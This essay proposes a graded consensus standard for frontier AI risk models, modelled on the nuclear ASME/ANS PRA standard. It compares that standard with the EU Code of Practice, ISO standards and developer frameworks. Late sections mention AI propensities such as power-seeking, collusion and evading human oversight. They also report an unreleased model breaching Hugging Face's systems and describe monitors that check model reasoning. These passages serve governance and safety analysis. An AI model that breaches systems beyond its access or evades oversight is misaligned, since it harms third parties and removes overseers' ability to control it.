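# Designing a consensus standard with capability categories for frontier AI risk models

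## Risk models, consensus standards and the proposal to grade them

A risk model is a structured account of how harm could occur, with estimates of its probability or frequency and its size. Operators of US nuclear power plants build risk models of their reactors using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a standard that sets out what these models must contain. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to judge how dangerous their products are, but they have no comparable standard. A proposed standard would list checkable requirements for AI risk models and define several grades of rigor for each, so that a small decision can rest on a rougher analysis than a large one.

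### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, reduces risk to three questions in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts begin with an initiating event that disrupts the plant's normal operation, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core, and estimate how often to expect it. Then they draw an event tree, a diagram that starts at the initiating event and forks into success and failure at each system that has to respond. Each path through the tree is called an accident sequence and finishes in an end state. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* gives just two end states for the most basic kind of nuclear probabilistic risk assessment, safe recovery and core damage.

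The smallest possible event tree has a single fork. Suppose (all the numbers in this example are invented) that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and that an emergency pump must then start. If the pump works, the plant recovers. If it fails, which happens one time in 100, the core suffers damage. The two branches come out as follows:

- Core damage: 0.001 per year × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years of operation.
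- Safe recovery: 0.001 per year × 0.99 = 0.00099 per year.

Analysts can derive the pump's one-in-100 figure with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Suppose the pump fails if its motor fails (probability 0.004), its valve sticks (0.003), or its power supply is out (0.003). Any one of these is enough, so the probabilities roughly add, to about 0.01. If the plant has two such pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if both pumps draw on the same power supply, one outage disables both, and the probability is about 0.003, thirty times higher. The NRC notes that analysts pay particular attention to problems of this kind, which can disable more than one component at a time.

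A real PRA has many initiating events and sequences. Analysts calculate the core damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. The NRC calls this analysis a Level 1 PRA. A Level 2 PRA extends it to releases of radioactivity from the plant, and a Level 3 PRA to injuries and contaminated land.

The analysis arrives at risk in the everyday sense, as frequency times consequence, only at that last stage. If the accident in the example did 10 billion dollars of damage, the expected loss would be 100,000 dollars a year. The product is convenient but loses information, since a plant that lost 100,000 dollars every year would get the same score. Analysts therefore tend to keep frequency and consequence separate. Training slides from Idaho National Laboratory define risk as the frequency with which a given consequence occurs. *The Role of Risk Modeling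 in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The NRC adds that nobody can reduce the results of a PRA to one number, because each outcome has a distribution of possible frequencies.

Those distributions widen from level to level. Level 1 has fairly small uncertainties because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well, while Level 3 has the largest because it depends on things like wind direction. The standards have matured in the same order. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* page, last updated in March 2025, the finished ASME/ANS standard for the type of reactor that US plants now operate covers Level 1 and a small part of Level 2, while Level 3 had only a draft for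 trial use. A separate 2021 standard, for other reactor designs, extends all the way to consequences. An AI risk model that ends in deaths or money lost corresponds to Level 3, so the nuclear precedent is least developed at about the point where AI analysts would most like to use it.

### What a consensus standard is

A consensus standard is a technical document that a balanced committee writes under rules for public comment, voting and appeal. US federal agencies use the working definition in Circular A-119, a policy revised by the White House budget office, OMB (2016). The process must be open to anyone with an interest, and no single interest may dominate. Participants must get notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and a fair way of resolving them. They must also be able to appeal on matters of procedure. Consensus means general agreement, "but not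 necessarily unanimity". In the front matter of the current nuclear standard, ASME (2024) states that the committee was balanced and that industry, academia, regulators and the public could comment on the draft.

Such a standard has force only when a legislature, a regulator or a contract refers to it. In the nuclear case, the top layer is federal regulation, which requires anyone who holds a combined license, covering both building and running a reactor, to develop a Level 1 and a Level 2 PRA and upgrade it every four years. Below that is the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, which describes one approach that the NRC's staff will accept. Plant owners may use another approach if it gives the NRC a sufficient basis for its findings. The guide endorses the ASME/ANS standard, with exceptions and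 clarifications where the staff disagree with the committee, and a procedure by which qualified reviewers check a PRA against the standard. The standard often uses words like "require" and "requirement", and the NRC explains that its own use of this language creates no regulatory duty.

The separation is not entirely clean. The regulation on combined licenses requires the PRA to cover the initiating events and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed consensus standards exist a year before fuel is first loaded. When a committee outside government finishes a standard on a new hazard and the NRC endorses it, later licensees must therefore cover that hazard too. This depends on endorsement, and the pace of endorsement has varied a lot. ASME and ANS issued one edition in February 2009, and the NRC staff endorsed it in March. The societies published a new edition in 2022 and revised it in 2024.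 Yet the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, last updated in August 2025, still gave the 2020 version of Guide 1.200 as the latest, and that version endorses the 2009 text.

Unlike a consensus standard, a company policy gives outsiders no vote and no right to appeal. The company writes it, interprets it and can rewrite it. Most of what governs risk assessment at frontier AI developers today began as company policy.

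### What frontier AI developers do now

The early examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish their own frameworks (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*).

Details differ, but the developer usually makes a conditional promise. It names a capability threshold, for instance that an AI model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. (Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.) The developer then runs evaluations. These include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of the system. Some developers also run uplift studies, such as trials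 that measure how much novice hackers gain from unrestricted access to a model. If the results cross the threshold, the developer commits to either holding the model back or strengthening safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests, monitoring, limits on access or security for the model's weights. Developers publish reports on the results, and Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to estimate risk consist largely of capability measurements.

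A capability score is the share of test tasks solved, so it is not an estimate of risk, which is measured in harm per year. Converting a score into a risk estimate requires several quantities that no benchmark contains, so Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and never as its output.

AI models with the same benchmark score can add very different amounts of risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of cyberattack twice a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. Expected damage is then $10 million a year. Now suppose the groups start using an AI model that solves 60% of a benchmark of hacking tasks, and its help raises their success rate to 1.5%. Expected damage rises to $15 million a year. If the model also makes the attack easy enough for another 100 groups to attempt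 it, equally often and with the same success rate, expected damage rises to $30 million. The model adds $5 million of expected damage a year in the first case and $20 million in the second. If the developer had kept the same model behind safeguards that criminals could not get past, it might have added almost none.

Evidence from risk modeling supports this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reviews a set of cyber risk models that split AI's effect into the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the success rate at each step and the size of the harm. The models showed uplift across attack types, but the factors driving it varied by scenario. If that finding holds up, there is no fixed rate for converting scores into risk, even within cybersecurity.

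Evaluations are still useful. They are repeatable and much cheaper than a full risk model, and a low score is a good reason to stop worrying about some pathways if the testers tried hard enough. Jackson and colleagues think benchmarks work best as indicators of whether a capability exists at all. Campos and colleagues go further and build a framework on measured thresholds, provided that these are set last. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold (they call it a risk tolerance), which is a level of estimated risk above which a decision changes. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A risk model then translates that limit into the test scores that should trigger action and the strength of safeguards that each score calls for. Aviation has a similar kind of limit, less than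 one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set one.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the thresholds in company frameworks were still largely qualitative or tied to capabilities as of September 2026. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern, but two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results meet it.

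### The missing definition, and the proposal

Legislators have begun to require risk assessment from frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms. These laws and codes mostly don't specify methods. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. It calls for risk modeling and risk estimation by "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, it does not define them, and there is no consensus on what they are. So one developer can submit a quantified model with every assumption listed, another can submit two pages of expert opinion, and a regulator who finds the second inadequate has no agreed text to cite.

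Requiring a particular method looks hard to defend at present. Analysts who favor detailed attack scenarios and those who favor Bayesian networks (graphs of variables in which each one's probability depends on others) have not agreed on which approach suits which risk. A standard also cannot simply adopt the nuclear industry's fault trees, which need components with known ways of failing. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI systems do not divide into such components. They recommend estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities.

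A standard can avoid part of this by specifying results and leaving the method open. OMB calls this a performance standard and tells agencies to prefer such standards where feasible. For AI risk models, it would require analysts, whatever their method, to state which scenarios they considered, where each number came from, how uncertain it is, and what would make it out of date.

The idea of grading comes from the nuclear standard. Its smallest checkable unit is a supporting requirement, which states what the analyst must do on one point. The analyst can meet it at different grades of rigor, called capability categories. In an illustrative AI version, which no body has adopted, the requirement might be to estimate how many groups attempt a given attack each year. At a lower grade, the analyst gives a range and the reasons for it. At a higher grade, the analyst uses incident records, corrects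 for under-reporting, obtains separate estimates from experts through a structured procedure, and logs each assumption so that a reviewer can tell when it no longer holds.

Requiring the higher grade everywhere would be expensive and often pointless. Jackson and colleagues argue that the same risk model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. A developer choosing between two safeguards may need to know only which one reduces the risk more. To claim that a system stays below a risk threshold, the developer may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound on the risk. The paper lists frameworks for matching a risk model's fidelity to its use among its research priorities. This is close to a request for graded requirements, but the paper doesn't draft any. No standards body appears to have published such requirements for AI.

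The nuclear term "capability category" is easy to misread when applied to AI. AI developers use "capability" to mean what an AI model can do, such as find a software flaw or plan an experiment. In the ASME/ANS standard, a capability category grades how thoroughly the analyst did the risk analysis, and so what decisions the result can support. A developer might have an extremely capable AI model and a risk analysis that only just reaches the lowest capability category, and that combination ought to worry a regulator more than most.

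## How the ASME/ANS standard grades rigor

In the ASME/ANS standard, capability categories apply to individual supporting requirements. A plant's risk model therefore receives many separate grades, and the plant's owner has to work out which of them matter for a given decision.

### From a hazard down to a single requirement

ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) has nine parts. Part 1 contains general rules on topics such as expert judgment and peer review. Seven parts each cover a group of hazards, such as internal fires, earthquakes or high winds, and the remaining part covers how to screen out minor hazards. Large early release frequency is how often an accident would release a lot of radioactivity before measures such as evacuation could take effect.

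Jung, Jin and Kang (2024), in *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022*, use the rules on fire to show how the levels nest:

1. **Part:** Part 4 covers internal fires while the reactor is running.
2. **Technical element:** one major task in the analysis, here the selection and analysis of fire scenarios (FSS).
3. **High-level requirement:** one objective within that task. There are eight, FSS-A to FSS-H.
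4. **Supporting requirement:** one checkable demand under an objective, such as FSS-C4.
5. **Capability category:** the grade at which the analyst meets FSS-C4.

High-level requirements are general, and the NRC expects analysts to meet them in every capability category. Reviewers decide whether an analyst has met a high-level requirement by checking the supporting requirements beneath it. Both kinds of requirement describe what a sound analysis contains and leave the method to the analyst, as ASME (2013) explains in its training material. For fires, the methods are in separate handbooks.

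Some supporting requirements are precise enough to check by calculation. Two fire risk requirements let the analyst drop a contributor that makes up less than 1% of the total, as long as all dropped contributors together make up no more than 5%. If ten minor fires each contribute 0.8%, the analyst can drop six of them (4.8%) but not seven (5.6%). An absolute test also lets the analyst drop a contributor that adds less than one core damage event per 100 million reactor-years and less than one large early release per billion reactor-years, under the same 5% cap.

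Other requirements leave far more to judgment. In 2022 the committee merged nine requirements on selecting electrical cables into one, and Jung and colleagues found that the merged version replaced many of the detailed items with the phrase "by using a structured and systematic process". Mergers like this helped cut the fire part from 169 supporting requirements to 139. Jung and colleagues expect the shorter text to be more efficient to use, which seems right for people who already know how to trace cables through a plant. Reviewers in a younger field would probably disagree about what "systematic" means.

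### What separates the categories

The 2009 edition, which the NRC still endorses, has three categories. They differ in three attributes that the NRC lists in Regulatory Guide 1.200: scope and level of detail, the use of plant-specific instead of generic information, and realism.

Higher categories require more detail. A Category I analysis has to identify which of the plant's systems matter most. A Category II analysis also has to identify the individual components that contribute significantly to the risk, and a Category III analysis extends that detail beyond the significant components.

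On plant-specificity, Category I lets the analyst use generic industry data, except where the plant has unusual features. Category II requires the plant's own data for significant contributors, and Category III requires it for all contributors where it exists. Using plant data can change an estimate substantially. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that pumps of one type fail to start once in 100 attempts across the industry, but have failed 6 times in 200 at one plant. If the analyst gives the industry figure the weight of 100 attempts, the combined estimate is (1 + 6) / (100 + 200), or about 2.3%, more than twice the generic figure of 1%.

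On realism, the standard allows simplifications to distort the conclusions moderately at Category I, slightly at Category II and negligibly at Category III. Most simplifications in a PRA are pessimistic. If an analyst treats fires pessimistically and floods realistically, fires will look more important than they are, and the owner may spend money on the wrong protection. The NRC warns that conservative assumptions can bias the ranking of risk contributors in this way.

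Much of Category II depends on the word "significant", so the NRC staff attached numbers to it. In the NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2009), the previous version of Regulatory Guide 1.200, an accident sequence is significant if it belongs to the top-ranked set that makes up 95% of the core damage frequency, or if it contributes more than about 1% by itself. A component failure or human error is significant if it passes either of two tests:

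- Its Fussell-Vesely importance, roughly the share of total risk that involves the failure, exceeds 0.005.
- Its risk achievement worth, the factor by which risk would rise if the failure were certain, exceeds 2.

The single emergency pump from the earlier example had a failure probability of 0.01, and its motor contributed 0.004 of that. The motor's share of the risk is therefore 0.4, and if it were certain to fail, core damage would be 100 times as frequent. Both figures are well above the cutoffs, so the motor is significant. These cutoffs apply to the plant's general-purpose model. When the owner uses the model for a particular decision, a contributor is significant if including it could change that decision.

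### Two requirements across the categories

The requirement for calculating core damage frequency shows the grading most clearly. In outline, the analyst may give a point estimate at the lowest category, but at higher categories must give a mean that accounts for uncertainty in the inputs, and at the top category must propagate the full probability distributions through the calculation.

A point estimate uses one number for each input. Suppose an analyst thinks a pump fails one time in 100, but sees a 10% chance that it comes from a bad batch and fails one time in 10. The most likely value for the failure probability is 0.01, while the mean is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and core damage follows when the pump then fails, the estimated frequency of core damage is 10 per million years with the point estimate and 19 per million years with the mean. The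 mean gives almost twice the frequency because it includes the chance of a bad batch. Analysts also have to allow for the state-of-knowledge correlation, which arises when one uncertain number is used in several parts of the model. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has issued guidance on it.

The requirements for human error follow a similar pattern. At Category I, the analyst may assign deliberately high probabilities to the operators' mistakes. At Category II, the analyst must study the significant mistakes in detail, including the time available and the procedures, but may keep the high probabilities for the rest. Category III required detailed study of every mistake.

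These are paraphrases. Anyone drafting an AI version should work from the exact wording of the standard, which ASME sells, because small differences in verbs ("estimate", "calculate") can separate one grade from another. The 2022 edition has an appendix on what the verbs mean.

### Why two categories remain

The committee removed Category III from every requirement in the 2022 edition. In the foreword, ASME explains that Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter to the risk. Analysts may go further, but a standard that sets minimum requirements doesn't need to codify the extra work. The human-error example supports this, because the additional effort at Category III went into mistakes that hardly affected the result.

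The 2024 edition keeps two categories. It consists almost entirely of editorial corrections, with expanded text in only two requirements, both on human reliability.

The 2021 standard for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant very probably has two as well. The NRC reports that the societies developed it at the same time as the 2022 edition and took much of its content and structure from that edition. NRC staff first issued a trial guide to using the 2021 standard in March 2022, and the agency announced a revised trial version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), in August 2026.

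For ordinary US reactors, the endorsed text will include Category III until the NRC staff endorse the 2022 edition, which they expect to do in their next technical revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200. This probably matters little in practice, because the NRC mainly expects Category II.

An AI committee could reasonably start with two grades. The nuclear committee had a third grade for about twenty years before dropping it, and a top grade that no decision requires is mostly a source of disputes.

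### Using the grades for a decision

The NRC recognizes that one PRA can meet different requirements at different categories. For example, a plant's PRA might use excellent pump data but only a rough analysis of fires. The phrase "a Category II PRA" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the PRA meets every requirement at Category II or only the ones that somebody checked.

The owner starts from the decision and works back to the grades. As an illustration, suppose the owner of a plant wants permission to keep running for longer while one of its emergency diesel generators is out for repair. The generators supply power to the safety systems if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The process goes roughly like this:

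1. **Define the decision.** The owner states the proposed change and the measures of risk that it could affect, here core damage frequency and large early release frequency.
2. **Find the relevant parts of the model.** The generators matter when the plant loses outside power, so the owner looks at grid failures and at the storms and earthquakes that could cause them. The NRC notes that this kind of request may need only a portion of the PRA, whereas sorting all of a plant's equipment by safety significance may need the complete model.
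3. **Set a category for each supporting requirement in those parts.** The owner might choose Category II for the reliability of the remaining generators. Category I could be enough for accidents in which the generators hardly matter.
4. **Check the scope.** If the decision depends on storms and the PRA leaves them out, high grades elsewhere don't help.
5. **Compare the model with each requirement at the chosen category.** Findings from earlier peer reviews show where it falls short.
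6. **Deal with the gaps.** The owner can upgrade the model or show that a gap has no bearing on the decision. For missing scope, the owner can also supply a bounding estimate, a deliberately pessimistic figure that the true risk is argued not to exceed, or ask for less.
7. **Document the result**, including the gaps and the reasons for accepting them.

The third step is the important one, but the original text left it vague. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, lists the NRC's comments on the standard. One comment amends the flowchart for this process so that the owner determines a category for each supporting requirement in each relevant portion of the model.

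Even a higher capability category isn't always enough, and the NRC warns against assuming that the state of practice suits every application. Its example is a plant owner who wants to inspect pipes less often. The owner needs a model in which individual pipes can fail, but PRA analysts don't normally model those failures, so a model can reflect current good practice without them.

### What the NRC adds

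In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC staff equate Category II with current good practice and expect it to be acceptable for most applications. They consider Category I sufficient for some requirements in some cases. The standard alone can't determine which category a given decision needs, so analysts need guidance like this from the regulator. South Korean analysts use the ASME/ANS standard within a framework similar to the American one, but Jung and colleagues complain that Korean guidance has too little detail on how to use the standard, or how to interpret peer review results, for a particular purpose.

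The exceptions and clarifications that the NRC staff attach to the standard usually come with replacement wording. Several of the changes that Sandia National Laboratories lists close loopholes:

- In a rule on bringing in outside experts, the staff changed "should" to "shall", because "should" sets no minimum.
- They replaced a list of suggested topics for peer reviewers with a required set.
- They added that reviewers must judge whether the assumptions are appropriate, since the original wording could make peer review look like a pure compliance audit.
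- They defined a significant change in risk insights as one with the potential to change a decision.

Peer reviewers do most of the detailed checking. Under the NRC's guidance, each reviewer should have experience doing the kind of analysis under review, and should not review work that they or their direct supervisor did or supervised. They don't have to inspect every calculation, but they must look at enough of the PRA to agree on each applicable supporting requirement. If a requirement applies to 50 systems and the analysts made errors in two of them, the reviewers can still count it as met, but a systematic omission means it isn't. In both cases the owner has to fix the errors or show that they are irrelevant to the decision. The NRC's staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the weak points the reviewers found.

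The NRC tested this arrangement before relying on it. *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NRC, 2007) reports that the staff issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use in February 2004, ran five trial applications, and revised the guide based on the lessons.

A separate document, Regulatory Guide 1.174, deals with how much added risk the NRC will tolerate when an owner asks to change the terms on which it licensed a plant. Its guidelines for core damage frequency fall into three bands:

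- **An increase of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year:** the staff will normally consider the request even without a calculation of the plant's total.
- **Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000:** they will consider it if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- **More than 1 in 100,000:** they will not normally consider it.

For large early release frequency, every figure is ten times lower.

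The staff intend these guidelines for mean values, so the grade of the quantification requirement can affect the outcome. In the pump example, the mean was 1.9 times the point estimate. If a proposed change adds 0.6 in a million on the point estimate and the same ratio holds, the mean increase is 1.14 in a million, which moves the request into the stricter band. The difference matters much less to an owner whose estimated increase is a thousandth of the limit.

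The figures are guidelines, and the NRC considers risk estimates alongside traditional engineering analysis and qualitative factors. They still give the categories much of their practical value, because an owner can see how close an estimate is to a threshold and decide how much more analysis is worth paying for. An AI developer can't make that comparison if it hasn't set a risk threshold.

### Nuclear elements and their AI counterparts

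The NRC lists the technical elements that a complete PRA must contain. Many have an AI counterpart, because a cyberattack or an attempt to build a weapon also takes a sequence of steps, each of which can fail. The analogy is weakest where nuclear analysts use physics. They can calculate how much cooling a reactor core needs and check the computer code they use against experiments. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for how good a refusal or a classifier must be to prevent a given harm.

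ASME's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard for Advanced Non-LWR Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a trial version, explicitly excluded only one kind of hazard to the public, deliberate security threats such as sabotage and terrorism. Misuse by people is one of the main things AI risk models need to cover. Past pump failures help predict future ones, but attackers notice which safeguards hold and change their approach.

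The table pairs the nuclear elements with possible AI counterparts. The pairings are an illustration, and no standards body has adopted them.

| Nuclear element | Possible AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event analysis: what disrupts the plant, and how often | Attempts at misuse, or unwanted actions that an AI system begins by itself | Partial. Attackers choose when and how to act |
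| Success criteria analysis: the minimum performance that prevents core damage | How well safeguards must work to prevent the harm | Weak. **No counterpart** to validated physics codes |
| Accident sequence analysis: paths from the first event to the end state | Steps from an attempt to the harm | Close |
| Systems analysis: combinations of failures that disable a system | Combinations of failures that defeat the safeguards | Partial for safeguards. **No counterpart** inside the AI model, which has no separable parts with known ways of failing |
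| Parameter estimation: failure rates and event frequencies | Number of attempts, success rates, and propensity (how often an AI system takes a given unwanted action) | Partial. Operating history is short, and each new AI model may behave differently |
| Human reliability analysis: operators' errors | Errors by staff who monitor the system or respond to alerts | Partial |
| Quantification: total core damage frequency | Expected harm per year, or the frequency of harm above a given size | Close in its arithmetic. **No counterpart** to core damage as an agreed intermediate end state |
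| Plant damage state analysis: grouping similar core damage accidents | Grouping safeguard failures by what the attacker has gained | Partial |
| Severe accident progression: how the containment building holds up | Detection and response after the safeguards fail | Partial. **No counterpart** to containment once someone has copied the model's weights |
| Source term analysis: amount, form and timing of the radioactive release | None | **No counterpart.** Harmful help has no physical quantity from which to calculate the damage |
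| Fragility analysis: chance that equipment fails in an earthquake or flood of a given strength | Chance that a safeguard fails against a given level of attacker effort | Partial. Effort is harder to measure than shaking |
| Plant walkdown: inspecting the real plant to check the model | Inspecting the deployed system, its settings and its safeguards | Partial. The reviewer needs access |
| Interpretation of results: main contributors and sources of uncertainty | The same | Close |
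| Documentation: enough detail to reproduce and review the results | The same | Close in aim, though much of the evidence is confidential |
| None | Uplift from the AI system | **No nuclear counterpart** |
| None: the 2013 trial standard excluded deliberate attack | Attackers' goals, resources and reactions to safeguards | **No nuclear counterpart** |

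## Existing AI documents as partial drafts

Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have published texts on managing AI risk, and a committee drafting a standard for AI risk models could borrow most of the elements it needs from them. However, the wording is rarely precise enough for two reviewers to reach the same verdict, and none of the texts grades its requirements.

The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The July 2025 text was still current in September 2026. Signing is voluntary, and in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories,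 including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

The international standards are broader. ISO 31000 describes a risk management process for any organization, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. IEC 31010 is a guide to risk assessment techniques. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages all its AI processes, including risk management. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models is closer to the subject, but its recommendations are also voluntary.

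*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with the international standards. The companies were specific about dangers, tests and responses, but often didn't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. The international standards call for those justifications, but they are abstract and change slowly, with ISO reviewing its standards every five years.

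Companies revise their frameworks much more often, so the 2025 wording that the Oxford group compared may not be current. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law. It described OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as still the foundation of the company's approach. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it doesn't seem to have published the new version yet.

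### Scenarios and estimates of risk

The EU Code requires signatories to analyze four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. For each risk, signatories write scenarios, model the pathways to harm, and estimate its probability and severity, much as nuclear safety analysts do.

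The individual clauses are much looser. The developer must write "appropriate" scenarios, and decides how many and in how much detail. Risk modeling must reach the "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines only in general terms, as the forefront of research and practice, beyond "best practice". The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers accept as working best. A reviewer therefore has to judge a developer partly by what its competitors do.

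The estimation clause is the weakest of the three. It counts both a probability distribution and a one-word score such as "moderate" as estimates of probability and severity, although nobody could compare the one-word score with a risk threshold.

ISO 31000 is better on what the analyst should consider, including sources of risk, possible events, consequences, and the limits of what the analyst knows. ISO/IEC 23894 adds that an organization should decide in advance how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will account for combinations and sequences of risks. Neither standard covers techniques in much detail. IEC 31010 does, and a separate IEC standard covers fault trees, but Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have done little to establish whether these techniques suit frontier AI.

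Most companies started from a fixed list of dangers instead of a process for finding them. OpenAI considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The "measurable" condition excludes dangers that nobody can measure yet, which a risk model should include as known gaps. Meta used threat scenarios and workshops with outside experts to look for new risks, which is closer to the approach in the international standards. Several frameworks mentioned threat models, but the companies rarely published those models.

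In its framework, NIST asks organizations to state why they are building a system, who it affects and in what setting. These questions are sensible for a hiring tool or a medical device, but they are harder to answer for a general-purpose model, and the answers wouldn't cover deliberate misuse. A 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues reports that most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

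### Uplift and propensity

The Code lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming as examples of evaluation methods. A developer can therefore satisfy the evaluation clause without comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

The Code is stricter about the quality of whatever tests the developer chooses. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (it is evidence about behavior outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary gives examples of ways to demonstrate these, such as using large enough samples, blinding, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. Because these are only examples, a reviewer can't fail an evaluation for lacking any particular one. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) would help a drafting committee because it sets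 out practices for designing, implementing, executing and documenting uplift studies and benchmarks.

One of the Code's clauses on testing is already close to a supporting requirement. It requires testers to at least match the misuse actors in the relevant scenario at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. If the scenario includes attackers who can fine-tune the model, testers who only tried prompts have not met the requirement, and a reviewer can see that from the record. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this part of the Code with what eight developers had reported. At least one reported cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could generate, and gave results over five attempts for some weapons-related tests. Those details help, but they can't show that testers matched the attackers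 until the developer also states what the attackers in its scenario can do.

For loss of control, the Code's largest gap is probably its treatment of propensity. It lists ten tendencies that developers should treat as possible sources of risk, including power-seeking, disregard for the law and collusion with other AI systems. But it has no provision for measuring how often a model shows any of them, or across what range of situations. Developers must sort models into risk tiers by capability, while considering propensity is optional. Two models equally able to evade human oversight could therefore share a tier even if one tries to do so a thousand times as often.

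OpenAI changed its practice after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The company also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A standard would still have to specify how much evidence is enough for each decision.

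ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's general framework do not treat uplift or propensity as separate quantities at all.

### Safeguards

The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it doesn't define a threshold for sufficient robustness. Its rule for testing safeguards is better, because it requires broader and deeper testing the more a developer's acceptance of the risk depends on the safeguard. A light test of a classifier is enough if the developer would release the model even with the classifier switched off, but the test must be thorough if the classifier is the only thing that makes the risk acceptable. The nuclear standard similarly requires more work on significant contributors.

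The Code is more precise about theft of a model's weights. Its reference attacker is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A reviewer could hire a comparable team and see whether it gets in. The Code describes no equivalent attacker for attempts to get past refusals or classifiers, and adding one would be a fairly easy improvement.

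The company frameworks are a good source of safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found many safeguards in them, such as misuse filtering, fine-tuning and staged release, that rarely appear in AI standards like ISO/IEC 23894. Companies seldom explained how they planned to implement these safeguards. OpenAI was a rare exception, and it also set out how it would judge whether its safeguards were sufficient. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes a typical process in which the developer's own team assesses the model's capabilities and then its mitigations. Outside assessors can support either stage.

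ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, calls for evaluating risk before and after safeguards. The EU Code's reporting rules include a similar comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison would be one of the most useful parts of a report if it gave both risks in the same units, which the Code doesn't require.

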